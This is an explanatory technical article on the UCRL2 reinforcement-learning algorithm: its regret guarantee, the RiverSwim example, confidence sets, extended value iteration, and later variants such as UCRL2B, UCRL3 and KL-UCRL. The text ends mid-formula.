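# UCRL2 and exploration in unknown Markov decision processes: the regret guarantee and its practical limits

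## Learning while acting in an unknown Markov decision process

UCRL2 (upper confidence reinforcement learning) is an algorithm for learning to act well in an environment whose rules the learner does not know. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) described it in full in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, following a shorter conference version. Its main attraction is a proven limit on how much reward it loses while learning. The proof covers any environment with finitely many states and actions in which the learner can get from every state to every other. With high probability, UCRL2's total reward there falls behind that of the best possible behaviour by an amount that grows only about as fast as the square root of time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

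In practice, UCRL2 learns slowly. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) wrote in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that UCRL2 and its variants had remained mostly theoretical because, even in simple test environments, they run for a long time before showing any learning. Explaining how this slowness is consistent with the proof requires a few definitions and a small example.

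### The model and the measure

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an environment in which a learner acts step by step. It has S states and A actions per state. At each step, the learner in state s picks an action a, receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. UCRL2 is given the sets of states and actions, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. The learner is never reset, so if it reaches a region with low rewards, it has to find its own way out.

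A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its average reward, or gain, is the reward per step it earns in the long run:

ρ(π, s) = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T → ∞,

where s is the starting state. The symbol ρ* stands for the average reward of the best policy. The regret of a learner after T steps is the difference between what that average would have brought in and what the learner actually collected:

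Regret(T) = T · ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Much earlier theory measured how good a learner's policy is once it has finished learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure, sample complexity, as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Unlike sample complexity, regret counts the reward the learner gives up while gathering data. The average loss per step approaches zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but stays fixed if regret grows in proportion to T.

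The learner has to balance exploration (trying actions to learn their effects) against exploitation (using what it already knows). This trade-off disappears if the learner has a simulator that lets it sample any state and action. UCRL2 has no simulator, so it can only learn about a distant state by going there.

### RiverSwim

The usual illustration is RiverSwim, a chain of states that *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits to Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman. The chain has six states along a river, and the learner starts at the left, downstream end and can swim left or right. Swimming left always works. Swimming right, against the current, moves it from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it in place. In states 2 to 5, swimming right moves it up one state with probability 0.35, leaves it in place with probability 0.6, and moves it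 back one state with probability 0.05. In state 6, swimming right keeps it there with probability 0.6 and moves it back one state with probability 0.4. The only rewards are 0.05 for swimming left in state 1 and 1 for swimming right in state 6.

The published versions disagree, so these numbers need justifying. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2011) give the 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05 in the text of *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. The two end states follow a figure by Alessandro Lazaric in Maillard's lecture slides, *Regret minimization in Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, and the general formulas in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) give the same end states. Bourel and colleagues drew the chain with 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05, and with a last state where the swimmer stays with probability 0.95. They almost certainly did not compute their table of diameters from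 that drawing, because its numbers give a diameter below 14 for six states, while the table has 14.72. The version with 0.35 gives the table's value exactly, as calculated below.

The rewards of 0.05 and 1 come from Bourel and colleagues. Other versions keep the large reward at 1 but set the small one to 0.01 (Lazaric), 0.1 (*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025)) or 0.2 (*A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020)). The original rewards were 5 and 10,000, according to *The many faces of optimism* (2008). Regret figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rewards match.

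Suppose a learner always takes the action that looks best under its estimates. It swims left and collects 0.05. It tries swimming right a few times, collects nothing, drifts back, and settles at the left end. By then its estimates may be quite accurate for everything it has seen, but it has never seen state 6. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* notes that this outcome is also common in experiments. The best policy, always swimming right, earns about 0.429 per step (derived below), so a learner stuck at the left end adds about 0.38 to its regret at every step. If it spends 10,000 steps there before discovering the upper end and swimming right from then on, its final policy is optimal, but it has still lost about 3,800 units of reward that a quicker learner would have collected.

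Adding random moves is a poor remedy here. A learner that tosses a fair coin between left and right at every step moves up with probability 0.175 and down with probability 0.525 in the middle of the river, three times as often down as up. A state-by-state calculation gives an expected time of about 735 steps to reach state 6 for the first time. With twelve states, the expected time to reach the last one is about 548,000 steps, because each further state roughly triples the wait. A learner that tosses the coin only occasionally, and otherwise prefers left, takes longer still. Maillard's slides list this fault of random exploration as "dithering", in which the random steps undo one another and keep the learner near its starting point. Reaching the top of the river takes many moves in the same direction, so the learner must plan to go there before it has any evidence that doing so is worthwhile.

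### Diameter, bias and span

How hard an MDP is to explore depends on how long it takes to get around in it. Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter D to measure this. For each ordered pair of states, take the policy that makes the trip fastest on average, and note the expected number of steps. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

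An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating: from every state, some policy leads to every other. In such an MDP ρ* is the same whatever the starting state, which is why a single number can serve as the benchmark for regret. Some condition of this sort is hard to avoid. An exploratory action may take the learner into a bad part of the environment, and it may then need up to D steps to get back to a good one. If there were no way back, one unlucky experiment could cost a fixed amount per step for ever. (Weakly communicating MDPs, a wider class, also allow states that every policy eventually leaves for good, and there the diameter can be infinite.)

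On RiverSwim one can work out the diameter by hand. The hardest trip is from state 1 to state 6, and the fastest policy for it is to swim right all the way. Write e₁ for the expected number of steps from state 1 to state 2, e₂ for the number from state 2 to state 3, and so on. From state 1 each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, so e₁ = 1/0.6 = 1.67. From a middle state k, the learner spends one step; with probability 0.6 it is still in k and has to start again; with probability 0.05 it is in k − 1 and first has to climb back. Hence

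e_k = 1 + 0.6 · e_k + 0.05 · (e_{k−1} + e_k), which gives e_k = (1 + 0.05 · e_{k−1}) / 0.35.

Substituting e₁ gives 3.10, 3.30, 3.33 and 3.33 for the remaining four stretches. The unrounded values for all five stretches sum to 14.72. Each further state would add about 3.33 steps, so a twelve-state river has a diameter of 34.72, which also matches the published value. The diameter grows roughly linearly with the length of the river, while the waiting time of the coin-tossing learner grows exponentially. The difference between 14.7 and 735 steps is roughly how much a learner could gain by exploring purposefully instead of at random.

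The trip down the river from state 6 to state 1 takes five steps, since swimming left never fails. The definition of the diameter allows a different policy for each trip. Under a policy that always swims right, returning from state 6 to state 1 would require a long run of slips and take about 16,300 steps on average. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* reports the same asymmetry for a version of the chain with other probabilities. Under constant upstream swimming, the expected time to reach the last state is at most about 22 steps, and to reach the first state about 752. Measures of difficulty based on one fixed policy, or on the worst policy, include these long travel times, but the diameter does not.

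The diameter takes no account of rewards. For that there is the bias of a state, its lasting advantage in total reward as a starting point. Two learners that follow the same best policy from different states will in the end earn the same amount per step, but the one with the better start keeps a head start in its total. Writing h(s) for the bias under the best policy, the Bellman optimality equation ties it to ρ*:

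h(s) + ρ* = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) ].

In this equation, the bias h(s) of a state s is the reward of the best action plus the average bias of the next state, minus ρ*, the optimal average reward per step. Only differences in bias matter, since adding a constant to every h(s) leaves the equation true. The span is the largest bias minus the smallest.

For state 1 of RiverSwim, the equation is h(1) + ρ* = 0.4 · h(1) + 0.6 · h(2), so h(2) − h(1) = ρ*/0.6. The middle states give the same recursion as the travel times, with every term multiplied by ρ*, because there is no reward on the way up and starting one state lower therefore loses ρ* for each step needed to swim up to the next. At state 6, ρ* = 1 − 0.4 · (h(6) − h(5)) = 1 − 0.4 · 3.33 · ρ*, so ρ* = 0.429.

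| Stretch of river | Expected steps, swimming right | Rise in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 to 3 | 3.10 | 1.33 |
| 3 to 4 | 3.30 | 1.41 |
| 4 to 5 | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| 5 to 6 | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| 1 to 6 | 14.72 (diameter) | 6.31 (span) |

If the last state were stickier, as Bourel and colleagues drew it, ρ* would rise to 0.857 and the span to 12.6. The diameter would stay the same, because the trip it measures ends on arrival at that state.

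When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span can never exceed the diameter D. A learner can travel from any state to a more valuable one in at most D steps on average, losing at most one unit of reward per step, so no state can be worth more than D units more than another. The span can be much smaller than the diameter, for instance when the state that is hard to reach is not worth reaching. Later work has therefore tried to replace the diameter with the span, and Boone and Zhang (2024) state their regret guarantee in terms of the span in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*.

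The bias also explains why even an optimal policy can have positive expected regret. A swimmer who knew the whole chain from the start and began in state 1 would still collect about 5.4 units less than T · ρ* on average, because the first trip up the river yields no reward. This shortfall stays the same however long the swimmer continues, so it matters little over a long run. Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, first compare the learner's rewards with those an optimal policy would actually have collected. They then drop the difference between the optimal policy's rewards and T · ρ*, since it consists of chance fluctuations and a start-up effect that no learner can influence.

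### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

UCRL2's approach to exploration comes from work on a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, which is in effect an MDP with one state. The learner faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts and chooses one at each step. Bourel and colleagues trace the idea of optimism in the face of uncertainty to work on this problem by Lai and Robbins in 1985. Under this principle, the learner rates each arm by the highest average payout still consistent with the data and plays the arm with the highest rating. The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm computes the rating by adding to each arm's observed average a bonus that shrinks as the number of plays N grows. In Maillard's slides, the bonus is √(2σ² log(t³)/N), where t is the current step and σ measures the noise. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.5 over 100 plays and another 0.4 over four.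 With σ = 1/2, the bonuses are about 0.26 and 1.32, so the learner plays the second arm despite its lower average. If that arm turns out to be as good as its rating, the learner loses nothing by playing it. If it turns out to be worse, the new data bring the rating down.

In an MDP, the learner has to be optimistic about the whole model, not just about one action at a time. A swimmer in state 1 soon learns that swimming right gives no reward there. It is worth swimming right only because there may be a reward five states further on. The learner therefore finds the best environment that its data do not rule out and plans for that environment, including the steps needed to reach the reward.

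### What came before

Several algorithms already offered guarantees for learning in MDPs. E³, by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, and R-Max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, both come within ε of the optimal average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ (δ being the allowed probability that the guarantee fails) and a mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps an optimal policy needs before its average reward so far is within ε of ρ*. Jaksch and colleagues found two faults in these guarantees. First, the number of steps grows as 1/ε³, so after T steps the average shortfall is of order T^(−1/3) and the total shortfall is of order T^(2/3) at best. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the square root of T is 1,000. Second, both algorithms need the mixing time as an input, which a learner in an unknown environment does not have. The learner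 can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it cannot know when to stop, and the guarantee then becomes exponential in the true mixing time.

The algorithms did reasonably well on small problems. *The many faces of optimism* lists total rewards over 5,000 steps of the original RiverSwim: 3.02 million for E³, 3.01 million for R-Max and 3.17 million for MBIE, an algorithm by Strehl and Littman. A learner that stayed at the bottom of the river would have collected at most 25,000, so all three found the top. On this chain, at least, the older algorithms' main weakness was the lack of a strong guarantee rather than poor performance.

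MBIE (model-based interval estimation) is the algorithm most similar to UCRL2, because it also computes an optimistic policy from confidence bounds. However, its analysis uses discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come, and compares the learner with an optimal policy only in the states the learner visits. Jaksch and colleagues objected that this comparison can hide poor performance, and considered the extreme case in which only the immediate reward counts. On RiverSwim, a learner that stays in state 1 and always swims left would then have no regret, since 0.05 is the best immediate reward available there. The same learner's regret against T · ρ* would grow at every step.

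UCRL2's direct predecessor is UCRL, which Auer and Ortner published in 2007. It already used optimism and average reward, and its regret grew only logarithmically with time. But the analysis assumed an ergodic MDP, one in which every policy eventually visits every state. RiverSwim violates this assumption because an agent that always swims left never leaves state 1. The old bound also depended on a mixing time taken over all policies and on higher powers of S and A. With UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues replaced the ergodicity assumption with a finite diameter, which requires only that some policy leads from each state to every other. They also removed the need to know a mixing time or the diameter in advance.

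### The loop of UCRL2

UCRL2 works in episodes, which are stretches of steps during which the policy stays fixed. Each episode starts from the learner's current state and goes through the same four stages.

1. **Estimate.** For every state and action, the algorithm takes the average reward so far and the observed frequencies of the next states.
2. **Build the plausible set.** It draws a confidence radius around each estimate, wide for pairs the learner has rarely tried and narrow for familiar ones. Every MDP that stays within all the radii counts as plausible. The radii are wide enough that the true MDP is among them with high probability.
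3. **Plan.** A routine called extended value iteration searches the plausible set for the MDP that offers the highest average reward, and finds a near-optimal policy for it at the same time.
4. **Act.** The learner follows this policy until, in some state, it has taken the chosen action as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together (or once, if it had never taken it before). Then the next episode begins.

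At the first step there are no data, so the radii exclude nothing, and every action has a reward of 1 in the most favourable plausible MDP. On RiverSwim, visits to state 1 soon accumulate, and the plausible rewards there narrow towards the estimates of 0.05 and 0. State 6 keeps its optimistic reward of 1 until the learner visits it. Once the radii for state 1 are narrow enough, the best plan in the most favourable model is to swim upstream.

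## Which models UCRL2 still considers possible

Two inequalities define UCRL2's plausible set. Let t be the current step, N the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s so far, and r̂(s, a) and p̂(s′ | s, a) the estimates from those N visits. An MDP with mean rewards r̃ (between 0 and 1) and transition probabilities p̃ is plausible if, for every state and action,

|r̃(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ √( 7 · log(2SAt/δ) / (2N) )

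‖p̃(· | s, a) − p̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ √( 14 · S · log(2At/δ) / N )

The right-hand sides are the two confidence radii. The logarithms are natural, and N is set to 1 for an action the learner has never tried. Both radii shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving one takes about four times as many visits.

The second condition uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions over all next states. Suppose the estimates for swimming right in the middle of RiverSwim are 0.05 for slipping back, 0.60 for staying and 0.35 for moving up. A model with 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 is at distance 0.4, because its probability of staying is 0.2 lower and its probability of moving up is 0.2 higher. In general, shifting an amount m of probability between next states produces a distance of 2m. The largest possible distance is therefore 2, which occurs when the two distributions have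 no next state in common. As long as the transition radius is 2 or more, every transition distribution counts as plausible, whatever data the learner has on that action.

### How many visits it takes to exclude anything

In the six-state river with two actions and δ = 0.05, log(2At/δ) is 13.59 at step 10,000, and the transition radius is √(1,142/N). The radius falls to 2 at about 285 visits. Until then, the plausible models include one in which swimming right in state 1 always leads straight to state 6, even if the swimmer has tried it 280 times and never got past state 2. After 1,000 visits the radius is still 1.07, so a plausible model can shift 0.53 of the probability to any state.

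The reward radius at the same step is √(53.8/N). If an action has always given zero reward, UCRL2 needs about 54 visits to rule out a mean reward of 1. The highest plausible mean is then still 0.999, and it takes 293 visits to bring it below 0.429, the average reward of the best policy.

This river has 12 state-action pairs, so a learner that could spread its visits evenly would need about 3,100 steps to bring the transition radius of every pair below 2. The number of visits each pair needs also grows with the number of states. At step 10,000 it is 571 on a twelve-state river and about 4,760 with a hundred states, even though swimming right still leads to at most three different states. UCRL2 cannot use this limit because, as Bourel and colleagues point out, algorithms of this type have no information about an environment's layout and face about S²A unknown numbers, or 72 for the six-state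 river.

The logarithm contains t rather than N, so an action's radius slowly grows again when the learner stops choosing it. An action with 300 visits has a transition radius of 1.95 at step 10,000. If the learner never returns to it, the radius is 2.26 at step one million, and the set again excludes no transition distribution.

### Where the factors come from

Jaksch and colleagues derive both radii from bounds on how far an average of independent observations can stray from its true value. For rewards they use Hoeffding's inequality. With n observations between 0 and 1,

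P( |r̂ − r| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For transitions they use an inequality that Weissman and co-authors published in 2003:

P( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. The L1 distance between p̂ and p is exactly twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any set of next states. That largest overstatement occurs for the set of states whose estimates are too high. So if the distance is at least ε, p̂ overstates the probability of some set by at least ε/2. For any one set, the estimate is an average of n yes-or-no observations, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such an overstatement to exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^S − 2 sets to consider (62 for six states), leaving out the empty set and the set of all states. By the union bound, the chance that p̂ overstates the probability of at least one of them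 by ε/2 or more is at most the sum of the separate chances.

Both inequalities hold for a number of observations fixed in advance, but the learner's visit counts depend on what it has seen. For example, a learner that abandons an action after a few bad results will tend to have low counts where its estimates are too low. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) handles this by treating the outcomes of each action in each state as an endless sequence of independent draws made in advance. The learner sees the next draw at each visit, so its choices affect only how many draws it has seen. If the bound holds for every number of draws at once, it also holds for the number the learner has seen.

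Jaksch and colleagues therefore apply a second union bound over all possible visit counts from 1 to t − 1. They allow the transition estimate of one pair to fail at one particular count with probability δ/(20·S·A·t⁷), and the reward estimate with a third of that. Adding up over fewer than t counts removes one power of t, and adding up over the SA pairs removes the factor SA. The total is

δ/(20t⁶) + δ/(60t⁶) = δ/(15t⁶),

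which bounds the probability that the true MDP lies outside the plausible set at step t. The sixth power is there for the regret proof, which adds these probabilities over many steps and then over every possible T. It is a very strict requirement. At step 10,000, with δ = 0.05, the permitted probability of failure is about 3 in 10²⁷. Summed over all steps from the first onwards, the failure probabilities come to less than 0.07δ.

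Solving Weissman's inequality for the radius with this failure probability gives

N · ε² = 2S·log 2 + 2·log(20SA/δ) + 14·log t.

In the running example, the three terms are 8, 17 and 129. Allowing for all 62 sets of next states adds very little on a river this short, and most of the width comes from t⁷. The sum is 154, whereas the radius UCRL2 uses corresponds to 1,142, because Jaksch and colleagues replace the sum with the simpler and larger expression 14·S·log(2At/δ) in the last step of the derivation. This expression multiplies the logarithm of t by S, which multiplies only log 2 in the exact sum. With the exact sum, the transition set would begin to exclude distributions after 39 visits instead of about 285. The same simplification affects the reward radius less, where the exact expression would lower the requirement from 54 visits to 38.

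The simplification does not invalidate the proof, since the larger set also contains the true MDP. But it makes an optimistic learner explore more, because the learner keeps acting on possibilities that its data have in effect ruled out.

The L1 distance can also be bounded without the factor 2^S. According to *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012), the probability that the L1 distance exceeds its expected value by more than ε is at most exp(−nε²/2), however many outcomes there are. The number of states then matters only through the expected value, which is at most the sum of √(p(1 − p)/n) over the next states, where p is the probability of each next state. For swimming right in mid-river, this sum is 1.18/√n regardless of the river's length. But the learner does not know p, so it cannot use this sum to set its radius. Bourel and colleagues thought it would be hard to derive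 an L1 bound that adapts to the number of states an action can reach. They and others instead bound the probability of each next state separately.

### Using the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance the observations could have. An event with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, but one with probability 0.05 has a variance of only 0.0475, so fewer observations are enough to estimate its probability to the same precision. Bernstein inequalities take the variance into account, and *empirical* Bernstein inequalities use the variance in the data, so the learner doesn't need to know the true variance.

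UCRL2B, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues analysed, builds its plausible set from such an inequality. For each next state s′, a plausible probability may differ from the estimate p̂ = p̂(s′ | s, a) by at most

2 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) · L / N ) + 6L/N, where L = log(6SAN/δ).

The probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The reward interval has the same form but uses the observed variance of the rewards instead of p̂(1 − p̂).

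The logarithm L contains the pair's own visit count N instead of the time t, so the radius does not widen while the learner visits other pairs. Fruit and colleagues can use N because they let the permitted failure probability fall as 1/n² with the number of visits n. The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so they can cover every visit count at once, and the true MDP stays in the plausible set throughout all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ/3.

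The factor S also disappears from the main term. UCRL2B needs a separate bound for each of the S next states, but this adds S only inside the logarithm. Summing the intervals over all next states gives a width comparable to UCRL2's L1 radius. The variance terms in this total contain the sum of √(p̂(1 − p̂)), which is at most √(Γ − 1), where Γ is the number of next states the action can lead to. For swimming right in mid-river, Γ − 1 is 2, however long the river. The algorithm does not need Γ as an input, because a state that never appears in the data has an observed variance of zero. S still multiplies the second term, because each of the S next states contributes 6L/N, but this term shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N.

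The gain is greatest for next states that the learner has never observed. In *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) note that a Bernstein bound gives an error of order 1/N for such a state, while UCRL2 may add up to order √(S/N) to its probability. Their algorithm, UCRL-V, also limits the probability of every set of next states, so a plausible model cannot raise the probabilities of all the members of a set to their individual upper limits at once.

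UCRL2B's intervals become narrower than UCRL2's only after many visits, because the constant 6 in the second term is large. In the running example, if an action has always given a reward of 0, UCRL2B needs 70 visits to rule out a mean reward of 1, while UCRL2 needs 54. UCRL2B's reward interval becomes narrower after about 94 visits. At 1,000 visits, its upper end is 0.09, compared with 0.23 for UCRL2.

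### Bounds that hold at all times at once

UCRL3, by Bourel and colleagues, also treats each next state separately, but it does not apply a union bound over every possible visit count. Bourel and colleagues attribute much of the looseness of UCRL2's intervals to these simple union bounds. UCRL3 instead uses a *time-uniform* inequality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every estimate in the sequence stays within its interval, however long the sequence is.

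For rewards, the argument resembles a bet. Let X be the sum of the differences between the first n rewards and their true mean r. For any number λ, consider the quantity

exp(λX − λ²n/8).

It starts at 1, and because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected value never rises. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who bets, at fair or unfavourable odds, that the rewards will deviate from r. Since the best value of λ is unknown, Bourel and colleagues average over all of them, using a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average is

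exp(2X²/(n + 1)) / √(n + 1).

A gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever owning 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the expression stays below 1/δ for every n. Solving for X and dividing by n gives the interval:

|r̂ − r| ≤ √( (1 + 1/n) · log(√(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

To hold for every visit count n, the bound now adds half of log(n + 1) to the logarithmic term, where UCRL2 adds seven times log t. To cover all state-action pairs and next states as well, UCRL3 replaces δ with δ/(3(1 + S)SA), which is 1/5,040 in the running example. Six visits without a reward are then enough to rule out a mean reward of 1.

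UCRL3 combines this interval with a Bernstein interval for rewards. The printed definition takes the larger of the two radii, but the regret proof works only with the smaller one, so the "max" is probably a mistake. Using the larger radius would raise the six visits to 41.

For transitions, a probability q for a next state is plausible only if it passes two tests. One is a Bernstein inequality that uses q(1 − q), the variance the observations would have if q were the true probability. Bourel and colleagues make this bound time-uniform by *peeling*, which divides the visit counts into blocks, each ending at a count about 1.12 times the last, and applies the union bound to the blocks instead of the individual counts. The number of blocks up to N grows as log N, so the union bound contributes only a log log N term to the radius. The other test adapts the betting argument to yes-or-no observations,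 which vary less than rewards in general when q is close to 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rewards and transition probabilities pass all these tests for every state and action at every step.

The table gives the largest probability that a plausible model can assign to one next state the learner has never observed. All values are for six states, two actions and δ = 0.05, and the UCRL2 values are for step 10,000.

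| Visits to the pair | UCRL2 | UCRL2B | UCRL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

UCRL3's values at 100 and 300 visits come from the betting argument, and the later ones come from the Bernstein test. Bourel and colleagues include both because the betting argument tends to give the tighter limit when data are scarce.

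None of the three algorithms ever rules out an unobserved next state. In a large environment, dozens of states that an action can never reach may each keep a small plausible probability, and together these can make the action look much better than it is. Bourel and colleagues therefore also restrict which next states the planner may use, and KL-UCRL, the variant by Filippi and colleagues, measures the distance between distributions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. Both changes affect how the learner searches the plausible set for its most favourable model.

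## How UCRL2 plans in the most favourable model

UCRL2 cannot find its optimistic model and policy by solving each MDP in the plausible set separately, because the set contains infinitely many. Jaksch and colleagues' extended value iteration merges them into a single MDP and solves that.

### One MDP with more actions

An action in the extended MDP combines an ordinary action, a plausible mean reward for it, and a plausible distribution over next states. In state 2 of RiverSwim, for example, the swimmer chooses to swim right and also chooses, within the confidence radius, the probability that swimming right succeeds. A policy for the extended MDP makes such a choice in every state, so it amounts to an ordinary policy together with a plausible model. The best policy in the extended MDP therefore gives UCRL2 both the most favourable plausible model and an optimal policy for that model.

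The merger works because the confidence radii constrain each state-action pair separately. Any plausible distribution for one pair can be combined with any plausible distribution for another, so choosing them state by state always produces a plausible MDP.

Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP. Let u_i(s) be the largest expected total reward that i steps from state s can bring in the extended MDP. The routine starts with u₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats the update

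u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s, a) + max over p̃ of Σ p̃(s′) · u_i(s′) ].

Here r̃(s, a) is the highest plausible mean reward, which is the estimate plus its radius, capped at 1. The inner maximum is over all plausible distributions p̃ for (s, a). After enough iterations, each new iteration raises u by nearly the same amount in every state, and that amount is the average reward of the most favourable model. In each state, the policy chooses an action that attains the outer maximum.

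At the first step of learning, when a reward of 1 is plausible for every action in every state, the routine stops after one iteration with all actions tied for best. In their experiments, Bourel and colleagues broke such ties by choosing at random among the tied actions the learner had tried least.

### The inner maximisation

For UCRL2's L1 confidence sets, the inner maximum has a simple solution, which Jaksch and colleagues took from Strehl and Littman's work on MBIE. The routine ranks the states by their current values u_i and adds half the radius to the estimated probability of the most valuable state, capping the result at 1. The probabilities now sum to more than 1, so it removes the excess from the least valuable state, then from the next least valuable, and so on until the sum is 1 again.

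Filippi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three states. The estimate for some action is (0.3, 0.7, 0), so the action has never led to the third state, and the values of the three states are 1, 2 and 3. Under the estimate, the expected value of the next state is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 2 = 1.7. Take a radius of 0.2:

1. Add 0.1 to the third state, which has the highest value. This gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), with a sum of 1.1.
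2. Take 0.1 from the first state, which has the lowest value. This gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1).

The expected value is now 0.2 + 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.9. No other distribution within the radius does better, because a distance of 0.2 allows only 0.1 of the probability to move, and moving it from the worst state to the best gains the most.

All state-action pairs share the same ranking of states, so the routine sorts the states once per iteration. Each of the SA inner maximisations takes a number of operations proportional to S, so the whole iteration takes on the order of S²A operations. Ordinary value iteration in a known MDP takes the same order of operations, since it also sums over S next states for each of the SA pairs. For a river with 100 states and two actions, that is about 20,000 operations per iteration.

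### When the iteration stops, and why it converges

UCRL2 stops iterating when the largest rise in value across states exceeds the smallest by less than 1/√t, where t is the step at which the episode starts. Jaksch and colleagues show that the resulting policy's average reward in its optimistic model is then within 1/√t of the best that any plausible model offers. At step 10,000 the tolerance is 0.01. Greater precision would help little, because errors of this size add up to about √T over T steps, which is no more than the order of the regret bound.

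Value iteration does not always converge. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, and state B gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A. The average reward is 0.5, but the values go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on. Because the states strictly alternate, each iteration raises only one of the two values, and the gap between the largest and smallest rise stays at 1.

UCRL2's optimistic choice of transitions prevents such cycles. In each iteration, the inner maximisation gives the state with the highest value u a positive probability of being reached from every state, including itself. Because the process can stay in that state, it cannot be locked into a fixed cycle. Jaksch and colleagues also use the fact that the plausible distributions for a pair form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. A linear function such as Σ p̃(s′) · u(s′) reaches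 its maximum over a polytope at a corner, so the extended MDP behaves like one with finitely many actions. The usual convergence proof then applies, provided that every transition radius is positive and at least one plausible MDP is communicating.

In the two-state example, with known rewards and a transition radius of 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, falling below 0.01 after about 45 iterations. With a radius of 0.02, this would take about 460 iterations. In a cyclic environment, this form of the routine therefore converges more slowly as the learner gathers data and the radius shrinks.

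*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a remedy that replaces each update with the average of the new and old values. This is equivalent to having the swimmer stay put half of the time, which halves the average reward of every policy and so leaves their order unchanged. In the two-state example, even without optimism, the second averaged iteration raises both values by 0.25, and the routine can stop. In general, the gap shrinks at least geometrically with averaging, though the theorem does not give the rate.

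### Probability for transitions that never happen

The worked example also shows the problem Filippi and colleagues found with the L1 set. The action has never led to the third state, yet the most favourable model gives that state a probability of half the radius. The radius shrinks with more visits but never reaches zero. With three states, two actions and δ = 0.05, it takes at least 14,700 visits to bring UCRL2's radius down to 0.2. Even if none of those visits led to the third state, the most favourable model would still give it a probability of 0.1.

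On RiverSwim this affects nearly every action. Swimming left in state 1 always leaves the swimmer in state 1. At step 10,000, after 4,000 such attempts, the radius is 0.53, so a plausible model can still include a 27 per cent chance of jumping straight to state 6. In that model, repeatedly swimming left from state 1 reaches state 6 in under four steps on average, compared with 14.7 for swimming right in the real river. The optimism that should draw the learner upstream therefore also makes a useless action look attractive. Filippi and colleagues regard this as an important reason for UCRL2's weaker results on sparsely connected environments, where most states cannot be reached from most others in one step.

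The opposite error occurs at the bottom of the ranking. With a radius of 1 instead of 0.2, the inner maximisation turns (0.3, 0.7, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0.5). The first state now has probability zero, although 30 per cent of the visits led there. This model must be wrong, because any transition that has been observed even once has a positive probability.

A third complaint is that the solution is unstable. It is always a corner of the polytope, so a small change in the values can move it a long way. Filippi and colleagues give an example with the estimate (0.15, 0.2, 0.65) and a radius of 0.2. If the values are 0, 0.05 and 1, the routine takes 0.1 of probability from the first state. If the second value drops to −0.05, it takes this from the second state instead.

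The bonus for unobserved transitions is the most important of these faults because it attracts the learner. The missing low-value transitions add to it, because UCRL2 takes probability from them to give to the unobserved ones.

### KL-UCRL: measuring distance by likelihood

KL-UCRL keeps UCRL2's episodes and its extended value iteration but replaces the L1 distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For an estimate p̂ and a candidate distribution q, this is

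KL(p̂, q) = Σ p̂(s′) · log( p̂(s′) / q(s′) ),

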